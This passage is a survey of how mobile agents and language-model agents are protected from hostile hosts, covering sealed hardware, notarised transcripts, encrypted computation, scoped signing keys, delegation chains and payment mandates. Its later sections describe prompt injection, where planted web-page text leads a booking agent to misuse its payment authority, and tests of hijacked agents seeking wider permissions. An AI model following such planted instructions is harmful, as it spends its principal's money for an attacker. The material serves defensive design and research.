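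The system was designed to catch workers who cheat to save effort, not saboteurs who would do extra work to produce a wrong answer. It also needed extra help from the programmer to handle programs that depend on outside input, and a shopping agent does very little except gather such input. According to the paper, the technique didn't transfer directly to mobile agents.

### Sealed hardware

Yee (1997), in *A Sanctuary for Mobile Agents*, observed that an ordinary server can see an agent's entire internal state, and argued that running the agent correctly may matter even more than keeping it private. One of Yee's proposals was a secure coprocessor, a protected computer that is attached to the host but that the host's operator can't inspect or control.

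In 1998, Wilhelm, Staamann and Buttyán's *On the Problem of Trust in Mobile Agent Systems* described how an agent could use such a device. The device generates a private key that never leaves it, and its manufacturer signs a certificate for the matching public key. The agent's owner checks the certificate and encrypts the agent with the public key. The host can't read the encrypted agent and can only load it into the device, which decrypts and runs it.

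One example is a shopping agent that carries the details of several credit cards and should reveal only one to a shop. The shop could keep a copy of the encrypted agent, let the agent pay with one card, then load the copy and claim to accept only a different card. To prevent this, the agent carries an expiry date, and the device has a clock and a small permanent memory. When the agent starts, it checks that it hasn't expired and that its identity isn't already in the memory, then records its identity there. A second copy finds the entry and stops. The device therefore keeps the agent's data private and prevents the repeated runs that traces and votes allow, but it still can't tell whether the fares the airline gives it are true.

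The owner no longer has to trust the host but does have to trust the device's manufacturer. Wilhelm and colleagues admitted that in theory this only swaps one kind of trust for another, but they thought it was a good swap in practice. They expected a few hundred manufacturers and millions of hosts, so experts could inspect the manufacturers more easily. Manufacturers would also have reputations to protect and, unless a host bribed them, nothing to gain from a faulty device. An unknown shop could buy a device from a respected manufacturer and win customers who had no reason to trust the shop.

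They imagined protecting the device with seals, video surveillance and surprise inspections, like the precautions around cash machines, but didn't claim that it would be unbreakable. In 2003, Claessens and colleagues considered trusted hardware too expensive for many uses.

### Evidence about language-model agents

Most language-model agents don't move between machines, but they often run on somebody else's computer. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, point out that the company hosting an agent can swap its model, change its inputs, or write its answers by hand. They cite developers who impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain.

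In a typical agent of this kind, the host runs only a small program that sends requests to a model on another company's servers. Grigor and colleagues use notarised web transcripts to prove what the program and the model sent each other. The host and an independent notary jointly set up the encrypted connection to the model provider, so that neither can complete it alone and only the host can read the messages. The notary then signs a commitment to the transcript, and the host can show a customer selected parts of the transcript while hiding passwords or private instructions. A published identity document lists the agent's model and tools, with instructions for checking the evidence for each.

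Where the messages aren't secret, the host can instead send them through a proxy inside trusted hardware, which is faster. Grigor and colleagues timed both methods, in seconds per message:

| Model | Direct | Hardware proxy | Notary, 1st message | Notary, 32nd message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |

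Later messages take longer because each request repeats the conversation so far. The delays are tolerable for an agent that makes a few important decisions. Grigor and colleagues built an agent that trades cryptocurrency, using the proxy for public market data and the notary for the model's decisions. Each decision took 5.8 seconds. A full mathematical proof that a model ran correctly still takes much more computation. They report that such a proof took about 15 seconds for a network with only 61,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), while large language models have billions.

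*Interaction tracing for mobile agent security*, an earlier University of Southampton thesis, treated a mobile agent as a black box and recorded only its inputs and outputs. A notarised transcript does much the same for a language model, but the host can't invent the record.

The owner still has to trust the notary not to collude with the host, and the model provider to run the model it names, because the transcript shows only what the provider's server sent back. A host can also ask the model the same question ten times and reveal only the answer it likes, or present an old answer as a new one. Grigor and colleagues list both as limitations.

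Someone with a copy of the model can check whether another machine ran it correctly by replaying part of the output. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. In *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2025), the checker's copy of the model receives the original prompt and the answer up to some point, then generates the next stretch, which should match the original exactly.

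When Chong and colleagues tested their method with Llama 3, a full answer of 792 tokens took 32.1 seconds to generate, and checking the last 50 tokens took 2.6 seconds, about a twelfth as long. Each token took slightly longer to check than to generate, so the time saved came from checking only a sixteenth of the answer. The researchers therefore rely on random sampling, as Monrose and colleagues did. If someone has altered two of an answer's 20 segments, ten checkers who each test one random segment will catch it about 65% of the time. If each tests two segments, they will catch it over 88% of the time.

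The replay works only on matching hardware. When Chong and colleagues generated an answer on one type of Nvidia graphics chip and checked it on another, the check failed although nobody had cheated, because the chips round numbers slightly differently. Outsiders also can't replay a model whose owner keeps it private.

Even perfect evidence of this kind shows only that a certain model received a certain input and gave a certain answer. The company behind the Boston travel agent could instruct the model to favour an airline that pays it a commission, and the transcript would still be genuine. If the company keeps its instructions as a trade secret, the traveller can confirm which model chose the flight but not why. The evidence would also be valid if the model had followed instructions that the airline had planted on its web page.

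## Keeping an agent's program secret from the machine that runs it

Replaying an agent's run can expose a host that altered the agent, but a host that only reads it leaves no evidence. Such a host could copy a traveller's $400 limit, a signing key or a company's formula for choosing suppliers. In the late 1990s most researchers accepted that a host has to read a program to run it, which was the reasoning behind the 1996 list of impossible goals. Yee wrote that agents on ordinary servers had "no hopes of keeping cryptographic keys secret".

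In 1998 Tomas Sander and Christian Tschudin argued that a host can run an agent's program without learning the function it computes. The host needs instructions it can carry out, but these can operate on encrypted numbers whose values it doesn't know. NIST explained the idea by distinguishing a function from the program that computes it. The host gets a working program for an encrypted version of the function and never sees the original function.

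### Computing with encrypted functions

The agent's owner has a secret function f, and the host has some data x. The owner encrypts f and sends the result, E(f), to the host. The host applies E(f) to x and returns an encrypted answer, which only the owner can decrypt to get f(x).

Suppose f(x) = 3x + 5 and the host's data is x = 4. The owner needs a form of encryption that lets anyone add two encrypted numbers, or multiply an encrypted number by an ordinary one, without decrypting anything. The agent carries the encrypted forms of 3 and 5, written E(3) and E(5). The host multiplies E(3) by 4 to get E(12), then adds E(5) to get E(17). The owner decrypts this and gets 17.

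A toy code makes the arithmetic visible. The owner picks a secret number, 1,009, and disguises each number by adding a random multiple of it:

- E(3) = 3 + 7 × 1,009 = 7,066
- E(5) = 5 + 12 × 1,009 = 12,113

The host calculates 4 × 7,066 + 12,113 = 40,377. The owner divides by 1,009 and keeps the remainder, which is 17.

This code would be easy to break, because a host with two encryptions of the same number could subtract one from the other to get a multiple of the secret. Loureiro and Molva explain in *Privacy for Mobile Code* that Sander and Tschudin instead used an encryption scheme whose security depends on a number theory problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

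The method doesn't protect the host's data. An owner who knows f and receives 17 can work backwards to x = 4.

Loureiro and Molva hoped that secrecy would also prevent tampering, because a host that can't interpret a function can't work out how to change the function to its own advantage. Whether secrecy does prevent tampering depends on the encryption. If the answer in the toy example is the price the owner will pay, the host can double 40,377 without knowing what it encrypts, and the owner will get 34 instead of 17 after decryption.

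### From polynomials to whole programs

Sander and Tschudin's first method covered only polynomials, such as 2x² + 3x + 5. The host knows x, so it can calculate x² and multiply it by E(2), the encrypted coefficient. It therefore only has to add encrypted numbers or multiply them by numbers it knows. The method couldn't multiply two encrypted numbers, as a program must when one hidden result depends on another.

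A shopping agent also has to compare numbers, for example to check whether a fare is below $400. One can write a comparison as a polynomial using arithmetic with remainders, but the polynomial may need about as many terms as there are possible fares. In 2000 Hohl pointed out that nobody had implemented the method, so its speed was unknown.

Loureiro and Molva proposed a method for functions of bits, which are 0 or 1. They wrote each output as a sum of products of the inputs, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. For example, "x₁ or x₂" becomes x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂. The owner puts the coefficients in a table F and disguises it:

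F′ = FGP + E

Here G adds the redundancy of an error-correcting code, P shuffles the columns, and E adds deliberate errors. The host multiplies its data by F′ and returns the result. The owner undoes the shuffle and corrects the errors, which is very hard for anyone who doesn't know the code.

Any function of bits can be written in this format, but the table has a row for every product of inputs, so two inputs need four rows and 30 inputs need more than a billion.

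In 2000 Christian Cachin, Jan Camenisch, Joe Kilian and Joy Müller removed the restriction to polynomials. Their method works for any function that a circuit of reasonable size can compute, where a circuit is a network of simple operations such as "and" and "or". The method needs only one message from the owner and one reply from the host, and its security depends on the standard assumption that a certain mathematical problem is hard to solve.

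Some early proposals built on a technique called a garbled circuit. One party gives each wire in the circuit two random labels, one for 0 and the other for 1, and then encrypts the table for each operation. Anyone with one label for each input of an operation can decrypt exactly one output label, without learning whether it stands for 0 or 1, and can repeat this step to work through the whole circuit.

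In the version for agents, the host prepares the garbled circuit and builds its own data into it. The owner's message lets the owner obtain the labels for their secret input without revealing to the host which labels those are. The owner then runs the circuit on their own machine. An agent could visit several hosts that distrust each other, and only its owner would learn the result.

### When the host can see the answer

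In 2001 Joy Algesheimer and three colleagues explained why no one but the agent's owner can be allowed to learn its result. As Claessens and colleagues describe their argument, a host that can see the output can keep rerunning the agent with different inputs until it knows what the agent does. It can also send back whichever output suits it best.

The host can work out f(x) = 3x + 5 in two runs. Trying x = 0 gives 5 and x = 1 gives 8, which reveals both secret numbers. A polynomial whose highest power is d takes d + 1 runs. If an agent accepts any fare up to a secret whole-dollar limit from $0 to $1,023, an airline can find the limit in ten runs by halving the range each time. Stronger encryption wouldn't help, because the airline is only using the program as its owner intended.

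A shopping agent that reveals nothing to its host can't buy a ticket until it gets home, because the airline has to know whether the agent accepts its offer. A hidden signing key has a related weakness, since the host could have the agent sign any message. Undetachable signatures are meant to address this by building the owner's conditions into whatever the agent signs.

Algesheimer and colleagues proposed using an independent computation service that stays online. The owner garbles the agent's circuit and encrypts both labels, for 0 and for 1, for each of the host's input bits, so that only the service can decrypt them. The host sends the service the encrypted labels that match its data, and the service decrypts only one label for each bit. The host can then run the circuit once, on that data, and see any output meant for it.

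The service sees only random labels, so it learns nothing about the agent's program or the host's data. But it must not collude with either side. If it gave the host both labels for each bit, the host could rerun the agent as before. If it told the owner which labels the host had requested, the owner could work out the host's data. Claessens and colleagues compared the service to a software version of trusted hardware at every host. Hosts have to contact the service each time the agent moves, which makes the agent less independent.

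The protection also covers only one agent at a time. If a traveller sends a new agent with the same $400 limit every day, an airline can offer each one a different price and narrow down the limit over a week or two.

### Scrambled code with an expiry date

Fritz Hohl, at the University of Stuttgart, proposed a less mathematical approach, in which the owner scrambles the agent's program. The host can still read every byte, but it needs time to analyze what the bytes mean. If the owner scrambles the program well enough, the agent may finish its job before the host finishes the analysis.

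Hohl, Baumann and colleagues (1998), in *AIDA I*, describe a scrambling program that turns the original agent into one that does the same job but has a different structure. Loureiro and Molva mention two of the techniques, splitting variables between several arrays and renaming them. Each agent has to look different, since otherwise a host could study one copy in advance and attack the next as soon as it arrived.

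The owner then estimates how long the scrambling will hold and gives the agent an expiry date. After this date, other hosts refuse to accept or deal with the agent. Anything valuable that the agent carries, such as electronic cash or a secret key, has to expire at the same time, so that a host that extracts the key a day later cannot use it.

Hohl and colleagues hoped that scrambling an agent's program and giving it an expiry date would solve most of the problem of malicious hosts. But two years later Hohl wrote that nobody knew whether any scrambling technique was hard enough to undo, or whether anyone could calculate the expiry date. NIST made the same criticism of the date, and found the examples of scrambling rather trivial. If the owner sets the date too late, allowing an hour when a skilled attacker needs 20 minutes, any key the agent carries is exposed for 40 minutes.

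An expiry date doesn't protect secrets that stay valuable after it passes. An airline that discovers a traveller's $400 limit after the agent expires can use it the next time the traveller books. The airline can also run several copies of the scrambled code without understanding it, so the rerun objection applies here too.

### What the impossibility result rules out

In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues asked how well any program could scramble another. Their demanding standard was that whatever someone can efficiently learn from the scrambled code, they should also be able to learn by feeding the program inputs and looking at the outputs, without seeing any code. They proved that no method can meet this standard for every program.

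The proof, in simplified form, uses a program that reveals a secret when its input is a program that behaves like itself. Anyone who has the code can feed it to itself and read the secret, however thoroughly someone has scrambled it, but someone who can only try inputs has practically no chance of guessing a program that works.

Barak and colleagues constructed these programs specially for the proof. The result rules out a universal scrambler that meets their standard, but it doesn't rule out protecting a particular shopping agent, or scrambling that lasts an hour, which was all Hohl wanted.

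Some narrow tasks are much easier to hide. Computers have long checked passwords by storing only their hashes. In 1998 James Riordan and Bruce Schneier applied this idea to agents. Suppose an agent is searching a database for a certain chemical, and its owner doesn't want the host to know which one. The agent carries a hash of the chemical's name and some encrypted instructions. When it finds a name whose hash matches, it uses that name to make the key that decrypts the instructions.

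NIST noted that a host in full control of the agent could change it to print the instructions instead of following them once the name appeared. A host can also hash every chemical name in its database and look for a match, so the method works well only when there are too many possibilities to try.

Theorists have since made progress with a weaker standard, indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can tell which of them the scrambled code came from. In 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to achieve this under well-studied assumptions, though their construction is far too slow for ordinary software. Even perfect scrambling would not stop a host from running the program as often as it liked.

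### Fully encrypted programs

Craig Gentry solved a different part of the problem in 2009 with the first fully homomorphic encryption scheme, which allows any number of additions and multiplications on encrypted numbers. Such schemes hide each number with a little random noise, which grows with every operation and would eventually make the number impossible to recover. Gentry's scheme periodically runs the decryption procedure under another layer of encryption, which reduces the noise without revealing the number.

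An owner can hide a whole program by encrypting it as data and having the host run a public interpreter on the encrypted program. The host can't see which way a decision went, so it has to calculate both branches. It also can't see when a loop has finished, so it must repeat the loop as many times as the longest case could need. Much of this computation is wasted, and it comes on top of the extra computation that encryption requires.

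Encryption of this kind doesn't show that the host ran the right program, so the host must also supply a proof that it did. In the 1990s Yee suggested that hosts provide holographic proofs, which an owner can check by reading a few randomly chosen bits. The host had to send the whole proof, or commit to it, before learning which bits the owner would read. In 2003 Claessens and colleagues thought these methods required too many resources. Later proofs are much shorter and quicker to check, and some are zero-knowledge, meaning they reveal nothing except that the claim is true.

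### The cost for language models

Both methods now work on language models, but slowly. In 2025 Jungho Moon and colleagues published THOR, a system that runs a model on encrypted text. On one graphics chip, THOR took 10.43 minutes to process a single input with BERT-base, a 2018 model with about 110 million parameters. Without encryption, this takes a small fraction of a second. THOR hides the text from the computer that runs the model, but it doesn't hide the model. This would suit a traveller who wants to keep an order private from the company behind the agent.

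A company could use a cryptographic proof to show that it ran the promised model without publishing the model's parameters. In 2024, Haochen Sun and colleagues proved a run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. In 2025, Wenjie Qu and colleagues reported that their system, zkGPT, could prove a run of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in less than 25 seconds.

These delays might be acceptable for one important decision, but an agent that books a trip may call its model dozens of times. Most agents therefore use neither method. Grigor and colleagues' trading agent relied on notarised transcripts and trusted hardware instead. Homomorphic encryption is practical for simpler jobs. Since 2024, Apple has used it to let an iPhone look up an unknown caller in another company's database without revealing the number.

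Even with faster encryption, an agent couldn't act on its own, because an encrypted model produces an encrypted decision, which an airline can't use to book a seat. The traveller's phone could decrypt the decision and send the airline only the order, which would keep the $400 limit private. But the phone would have to do the same each time the agent needed to open a web page or check a fare, so it would have to stay connected for the whole job, which mobile agents were supposed to make unnecessary.

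## Giving an agent limited power to sign, spend and delegate

Encryption could in principle hide an agent's signing key from its host, but in the 1990s nobody could make this practical for a shopping agent. Some researchers therefore assumed that a host might steal the key or mislead the agent, and tried to limit the damage. Claessens and colleagues compared this to parents sending a child to the shop with a little more money than the shopping should cost and no credit card.

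### Small purses and short-lived keys

Electronic cash makes it easy to limit an agent's spending, because the owner can give the agent a fixed number of coins. If the Boston agent carries $400 and a dishonest airline takes it all, the traveller loses that money and has no ticket, but the rest of their money is safe.

X-Cash, which Markus Jakobsson and Ari Juels proposed in 1998, replaces the coins with a small program that calculates how much the traveller would pay for a given offer. The traveller signs the program before the agent leaves. An airline sends the program and its own signed offer to the traveller's bank, which runs the program and pays the resulting amount. The airline can't change the program without invalidating the signature, and it gets no money until it has committed to an offer. But it can try the program on many offers first and submit only the one that suits it best.

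An agent's power to sign is harder to limit. An ordinary private key works on any document, for any amount, until it expires or its owner cancels it. Romão and da Silva (2001) pointed out in *Secure Mobile Agent Digital Signatures with Proxy Certificates* that an agent that signs with its owner's key has to carry a copy of the key out of its protected environment and onto the host.

Romão and da Silva first proposed the proxy certificate in 1999. The owner creates a new pair of keys for the agent and signs a certificate stating that signatures made with the new key bind the owner. The certificate expires soon and can include limits, such as the most the agent may spend at any one host. The owner doesn't have to cancel a stolen key, because it soon becomes worthless. If a host finds the key before then, the limits still apply. Romão and da Silva applied the method to SET/A, their agent-based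 payment system.

A limit for each host still allows a thief to spend $400 at each of ten hosts. Server-supported signatures, which Asokan, Tsudik and Waidner proposed in 1997, can limit the number of purchases instead. The owner prepares a chain of secret values, each the hash of the next, and a server signs a document only for someone who reveals the next value. An agent carrying three values can therefore get at most three signatures. If a thief uses one, the server will detect it the next time the agent or its owner asks for a signature. However, every purchase requires contact with a server that both sides trust.

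### Signatures that carry the owner's conditions

In *Protecting Mobile Agents Against Malicious Hosts*, Sander and Tschudin (1998) proposed undetachable signatures, which would let a host run a signing function without being able to separate it from the owner's conditions. Their construction turned out to be insecure, but in 2000 Kotzanikolaou, Burmester and Chrissikopoulos built one from RSA, a widely used signature method.

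An RSA key has two public numbers, n and e, and a private number d. The owner signs a number m by calculating mᵈ mod n, which is the remainder when mᵈ is divided by n. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power e, which gives m again. The undetachable version has three steps:

1. The owner hashes their name and conditions to get a number h, and calculates k = hᵈ mod n. The agent carries h and k, but not d.
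2. The host hashes its own name, the owner's name and its bid to get a number x.
3. The host calculates the message hˣ mod n and the signature kˣ mod n.

The signature is valid because (hᵈ)ˣ equals (hˣ)ᵈ. The host has in effect signed the message with the owner's key without ever having d.

Suppose that n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, and that the traveller's conditions (a direct flight to Boston on Friday for no more than $400) hash to h = 2. The agent carries k = 29, the remainder when 2⁷ = 128 is divided by 33. An airline's bid hashes to x = 3. The message is hˣ = 2³ = 8, and the signature is 2, the remainder when kˣ = 29³ = 24,389 is divided by 33. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power e, which gives 2³ = 8 and matches the message.

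If the airline changed the amount in the conditions to $4,000, the hash would also change, for example to 5. The airline would then need 5⁷ mod 33, which is 14, but it can't calculate this without d, and knowing 29 doesn't help. With numbers this small, the airline could split 33 into 3 × 11 and work out d. Real keys are hundreds of digits long to prevent this.

The host can still sign a $900 bid, because the arithmetic only attaches the $400 condition to the bid, and somebody has to compare the two and reject the order. It can also bid $399 for a seat that it normally sells for $310, or sign several bids and claim that the traveller ordered several seats.

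Claessens and colleagues pointed out another weakness. The signature doesn't prove which host made it, because the host's name is only one of the inputs to x. An airline could therefore make out an order in a rival's name. In 2001 Kim and colleagues proposed having the host sign as well, using a one-time key. Signing a second message reveals the host's private keys.

### The same protection from ordinary certificates

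Borselius, Mitchell and Wilson (2002), in *A pragmatic alternative to undetachable signatures*, argued that well-established methods could do the same job. Their scheme is close to a proxy certificate. The traveller creates a key pair for the agent and signs a short-lived certificate containing the agent's public key and a string of rules, R. The agent carries its private key, this certificate and the traveller's own certificate. When the agent orders a ticket, the airline checks that:

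- a recognised authority has certified the traveller's key
- the traveller's key signed the agent's certificate
- the order obeys R
- the agent's key signed the order.

A host can copy the agent's private key and sign anything, but anyone who checks an order that breaks R will see that it is invalid. Borselius and colleagues considered this protection very similar to that of undetachable signatures. The scheme also requires less computation from the agent, which calculates one signature instead of two full-size powers. The traveller has to generate a key pair, which is slow, but can do so in advance.

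They suggested that such a short-lived key could be small, perhaps 512 bits, because nobody could break it before it expired. That advice is out of date, because people can now break 512-bit RSA keys in hours.

A short-lived key causes a problem if the parties dispute an order a year later, because someone may have broken the key by then and forged the signature. Borselius and colleagues therefore proposed that the host add the time and its own signature to everything the agent signs. The host's signature also records where the agent ran, so it would expose an airline that made out orders in a rival's name.

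### Splitting the key among several agents

Another way to protect a key is to divide it among several agents on different hosts, so that no host ever has all of it. With the toy RSA key, the traveller splits d = 7 into 3 and 4 and gives one part to each of two agents. To sign the message 8, the first agent calculates 8³ mod 33 = 17 and the second calculates 8⁴ mod 33 = 4. Multiplying these results gives 68, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 33. This is the same signature as before, produced without either agent revealing its part of the key.

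More elaborate schemes let any *k* of *n* agents sign together. With five agents and a threshold of three, two dishonest hosts can't sign anything, even if they collude. They also can't block a purchase by refusing to take part, because the other three agents can still sign. Claessens and colleagues suggested that the other agents should cooperate only if the host asking for a signature proves that it ran its agent correctly.

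Dividing the power to sign among several hosts protects the key much better than hoping that a host won't find it, but it requires several independent hosts to take part in a single purchase. Claessens and colleagues found it unclear how anyone would use such schemes in the electronic commerce of the time. *On Mobile Agent Based Transactions in Moderately Hostile Environments*, by Borselius, Mitchell and Wilson, proposed two methods for when some of the hosts an agent visits are malicious. The first divides the power to sign in this way, and the second makes all the decisions on a single trusted host, which sends agents out to the rest.

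### Passing authority along a chain

An agent may hand part of its job to another agent, which then needs some authority of its own. In the mid-1990s, certificates proved only who held a key, so each application had to look up separately what that person was allowed to do. Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy (1996), in *Decentralized Trust Management*, proposed attaching permissions directly to keys. With their system, PolicyMaker, a company could let a key sign purchase orders for up to $500 alone, or up to $5,000 if another authorised key signed too. The seller wouldn't need to know whose keys they were.

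Each permission comes with a filter, a small program that accepts or rejects a request. The holder of a key can pass permission to another key and add a further filter. PolicyMaker approves a request only if it finds a chain from the local policy to the key making the request, and every filter on the chain accepts it. A company might set up this chain:

| Who grants permission | Who receives it | Filter |
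| --- | --- | --- |
| Company policy | Travel office | Travel, up to $5,000 |
| Travel office | Booking agent | Travel, up to $1,000 |
| Booking agent | Hotel agent | Hotels, up to $300 |

The hotel agent can book a room for $250 but not for $350. If an attacker took over the booking agent and used it to raise the hotel agent's limit to $2,000, a $1,500 room would still fail the travel office's filter, so an agent can't delegate more authority than it has.

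A new credential can add permissions but never remove them, so the company can't cancel a key by issuing another certificate. Blaze and colleagues suggested making a key valid only with a recent statement from a revocation service. The company would also have to track the total of all orders, because a filter that checks only the amount of each order will accept ten orders of $1,000. Blaze and colleagues warned that people must write filters carefully to reflect what the policy's author intended, and that some policies would have unexpected consequences.

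### Proving who acted

*Decentralized Trust Management* dealt with whether a key had permission, while Bruno Crispo was more interested in who had used it. In *A Note About the Semantics of Delegation*, Crispo and Christianson imagined a service that finds cheap flights for a company and offers a refund if the company finds the same flight for less. In the usual method of delegation, the company creates the key pair and gives the private key to the service's agent. Because the company also has the key, it could book the second-cheapest flight itself, make it look as though the agent had done so, and claim the refund.

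The usual method lets a principal share its rights with an agent but assumes that the principal will never cheat the agent. That assumption may be reasonable for a manager and a secretary in the same office, but not for a company and a service it found on the internet. Borselius and colleagues acknowledged that their scheme has the same weakness. A traveller could sign an order with the agent's key, then deny signing it and blame the host, though the host's own signature makes this harder.

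Crispo and Christianson proposed to fix this by having the agent's side create the key pair. The company asks which key the service will use, and the service sends only the public half. The company then signs a token that names both parties, the public key, the task and the period. An airline can check the token as before, but now only the service can sign a booking with that key. They called this delegation of responsibility. By responsibility they meant only who most likely carried out an action, and they left the legal question to others.

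The method works best if the service keeps the private key on its own computer. If a mobile agent carries the key, any host that reads it can also sign with it, and the record will show only that the company didn't make the booking.

### The confused deputy

A signature can prove that an agent acted and had permission, but not that it used the permission for the right purpose. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about this problem from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

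Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. That directory also held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write the debugging output to it. The customer had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

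None of the obvious repairs worked well. The compiler could reject the billing file as a destination for customers' output, but the directory held other sensitive files. It could reject the whole directory, but some customers might have a legitimate reason to send output there. Tymshare added a command that let the compiler choose between its own authority and the customer's, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. The rules for opening a file eventually contained 14 "ands" and "ors".

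Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references to files that also grant permission to use them. The compiler would have a capability for the statistics file, and customers would supply one for their debugging output. A customer with no right to write to the billing file wouldn't have a capability for it and couldn't use its name instead.

Prompt injection is a similar problem. An attacker with no authority to spend the traveller's money can plant an instruction on a web page to buy the premium fare. If the Boston agent follows it, the agent uses the authority the traveller gave it for the attacker's purpose.

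Capabilities would help an agent that has separate jobs. An agent that only summarises web pages can run without permission to pay, so an instruction planted in a page can't make it pay. Capabilities help less when one job requires both reading pages and paying, as booking a flight does. The agent's language model receives both the traveller's order and the airlines' pages as text. A programmer could rewrite Hardy's compiler to use the right capability for each file, but nobody has found a reliable way to make a language model ignore every planted instruction.

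### Credentials for language-model agents

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) recommend that when an agent buys a flight, the credit card stay with the booking service, which can enforce the spending limit itself. They point out that giving the model the card number and telling it to stay within a budget relies on the model never making a mistake or falling for an attack.

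The service then needs to identify whom the agent represents. South and colleagues call delegation authenticated if other parties can verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that this person has given it the necessary permissions. The user signs a credential that identifies the agent and its properties, specifies what it may do and in which contexts, and includes information about the user.

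South and colleagues build this on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two existing standards that let people sign in to websites and allow applications to read data such as their calendars. They also propose translating permissions from ordinary language into precise rules that a service can enforce and an auditor can inspect. As with formal policies, a mistranslation could go unnoticed.

The credential can list what an agent is unable to do as well as what it may do. In one of South and colleagues' examples, a doctor's agent can read text but not watch video. It logs in to a medical portal as the doctor, misses a specialist's video assessment, and bases its recommendation on the written notes alone. If the credential had listed this limitation, the portal could have asked a person to review the video. Someone could also give an assistant separate credentials for work and home, so that a service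 would refuse to let it use work documents to fill in a personal form.

### Signed mandates for payments

Payment companies have begun to build credentials of this kind. In April 2025, Mastercard launched Agent Pay, which gives registered agents digital tokens tied to individual users (Vorniceanu, 2026, *The road to agentic commerce*). Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed instructions called mandates. Google developed it with more than 60 other companies, including American Express and PayPal (IBM, *AI gets a wallet*).

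A user who is present can approve the exact purchase. For purchases made while the user is away, AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, describes a longer procedure. For the Boston flight, it would work like this:

1. The traveller approves the conditions on a trusted screen and signs "open" mandates for the purchase and the payment. These contain the agent's public key and should expire as soon as the task allows.
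2. The agent chooses a flight, and the airline signs a description of the order.
3. The agent signs "closed" mandates for this order. Each contains a hash of the airline's description, so nobody can switch the order afterwards.
4. The company that holds the traveller's payment details checks the payment against the traveller's conditions and releases a payment credential.
5. The airline checks the order against the conditions that apply to it, and its payment processor checks that the credential is for this order.
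6. The airline and the processor issue receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute together with the mandates.

The open mandate is much like a proxy certificate, with a key for the agent, a short lifetime and a list of conditions. AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. It bars language models from the trusted screen and requires ordinary program code to do all the checks, even if a company uses a language model for the rest of its work.

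One rule does depend on the agent. It must not use an open mandate for another order unless it has received a rejection for the previous one, or it could buy two flights with one permission. An agent controlled by an attacker may break this rule, so the companies that verify mandates must also check that a mandate is still unused. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, includes this check.

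Spending is harder to track when several requests arrive at once. If an agent has $400 to spend in total and sends two $300 orders at the same moment, each may look acceptable on its own. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that avoids this by reserving the money for one order before processing the next. The protocol checks each order against both the per-purchase and overall limits, then issues a single-use credential.

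AP2 is still young. Version 0.2, which added purchases without the user present, has a pre-release number, according to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its sign-in standards, now looks after AP2. Shops can already declare support for AP2 mandates through a related shopping standard, but OpenAI and Stripe have a rival protocol for checkouts, and Visa has one for proving to shops that an agent is genuine. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win.

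### Testing the limits on a hijacked agent

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) assume that an attacker completely controls what an agent's language model writes, and ask whether the agent is still limited to what its principal has authorised. They work for VotalAI, which sells security software for agents.

To meet this standard, they wrote an authorisation broker, a program of about 160 lines that stands between agents and their tools. It gives each agent a token listing what the agent may do, and checks the token before every action without consulting the model. The researchers tried four attacks:

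| Attack | How the broker responds |
| --- | --- |
| Planted text leads an agent to misuse its authority | It refuses any action that the token doesn't allow |
| A thief copies a token and uses it elsewhere | It accepts a token only from the program it was issued to |
| Planted text leads an agent to seek wider permissions | It lets permissions shrink but never grow |
| An attacker takes over a sub-agent | It gives each sub-agent a token for its own part of the job |

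All four attacks succeeded against a typical setup, in which every agent shared one powerful token and the model decided what to allow, but the broker blocked them all. It also withstood 11 attacks on its own design and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. Each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second, which is negligible compared with the time a language model takes to respond.

The researchers then simulated 2,000 cases in which an attacker took over a sub-agent in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. The attacker could take all 8,100 with the shared token, but an average of only 1.5 with the broker. The average is low mostly because the researchers gave the sub-agents small jobs, and the broker allows exactly what the token lists. A sub-agent with a broader job would be more dangerous. But the result shows that adding tools to the system need not give a hijacked sub-agent more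 power.

The tests used scripted attacks and no live language model. That is reasonable for testing whether the broker enforces its rules, but it doesn't show whether agents could still do useful work with such narrow permissions. The broker also depends on identifying programs correctly. In a test where the attacker could present both a stolen token and the victim's identity, the token worked.

Dantuluri and Sundi also examined four widely used systems for building or connecting agents. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen had no built-in limits of this kind and left them to developers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, had some, including short-lived tokens that work only on one server. But these limits protect people only if servers implement them. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a 2026 survey by H. Zhou and four co-authors of 7,973 MCP servers on the internet,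 which found that more than 40% offered tools without checking who was asking. The survey also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in how each checked identity.

### Bad service within the limits

Even a perfect broker has to allow what the principal has authorised, so Dantuluri and Sundi's broker can stop a confused deputy only when the misuse falls outside the agent's token. If the traveller has authorised any direct flight to Boston on Friday for up to $400, planted text can still lead the agent to buy a $399 seat when another airline has one for $310.

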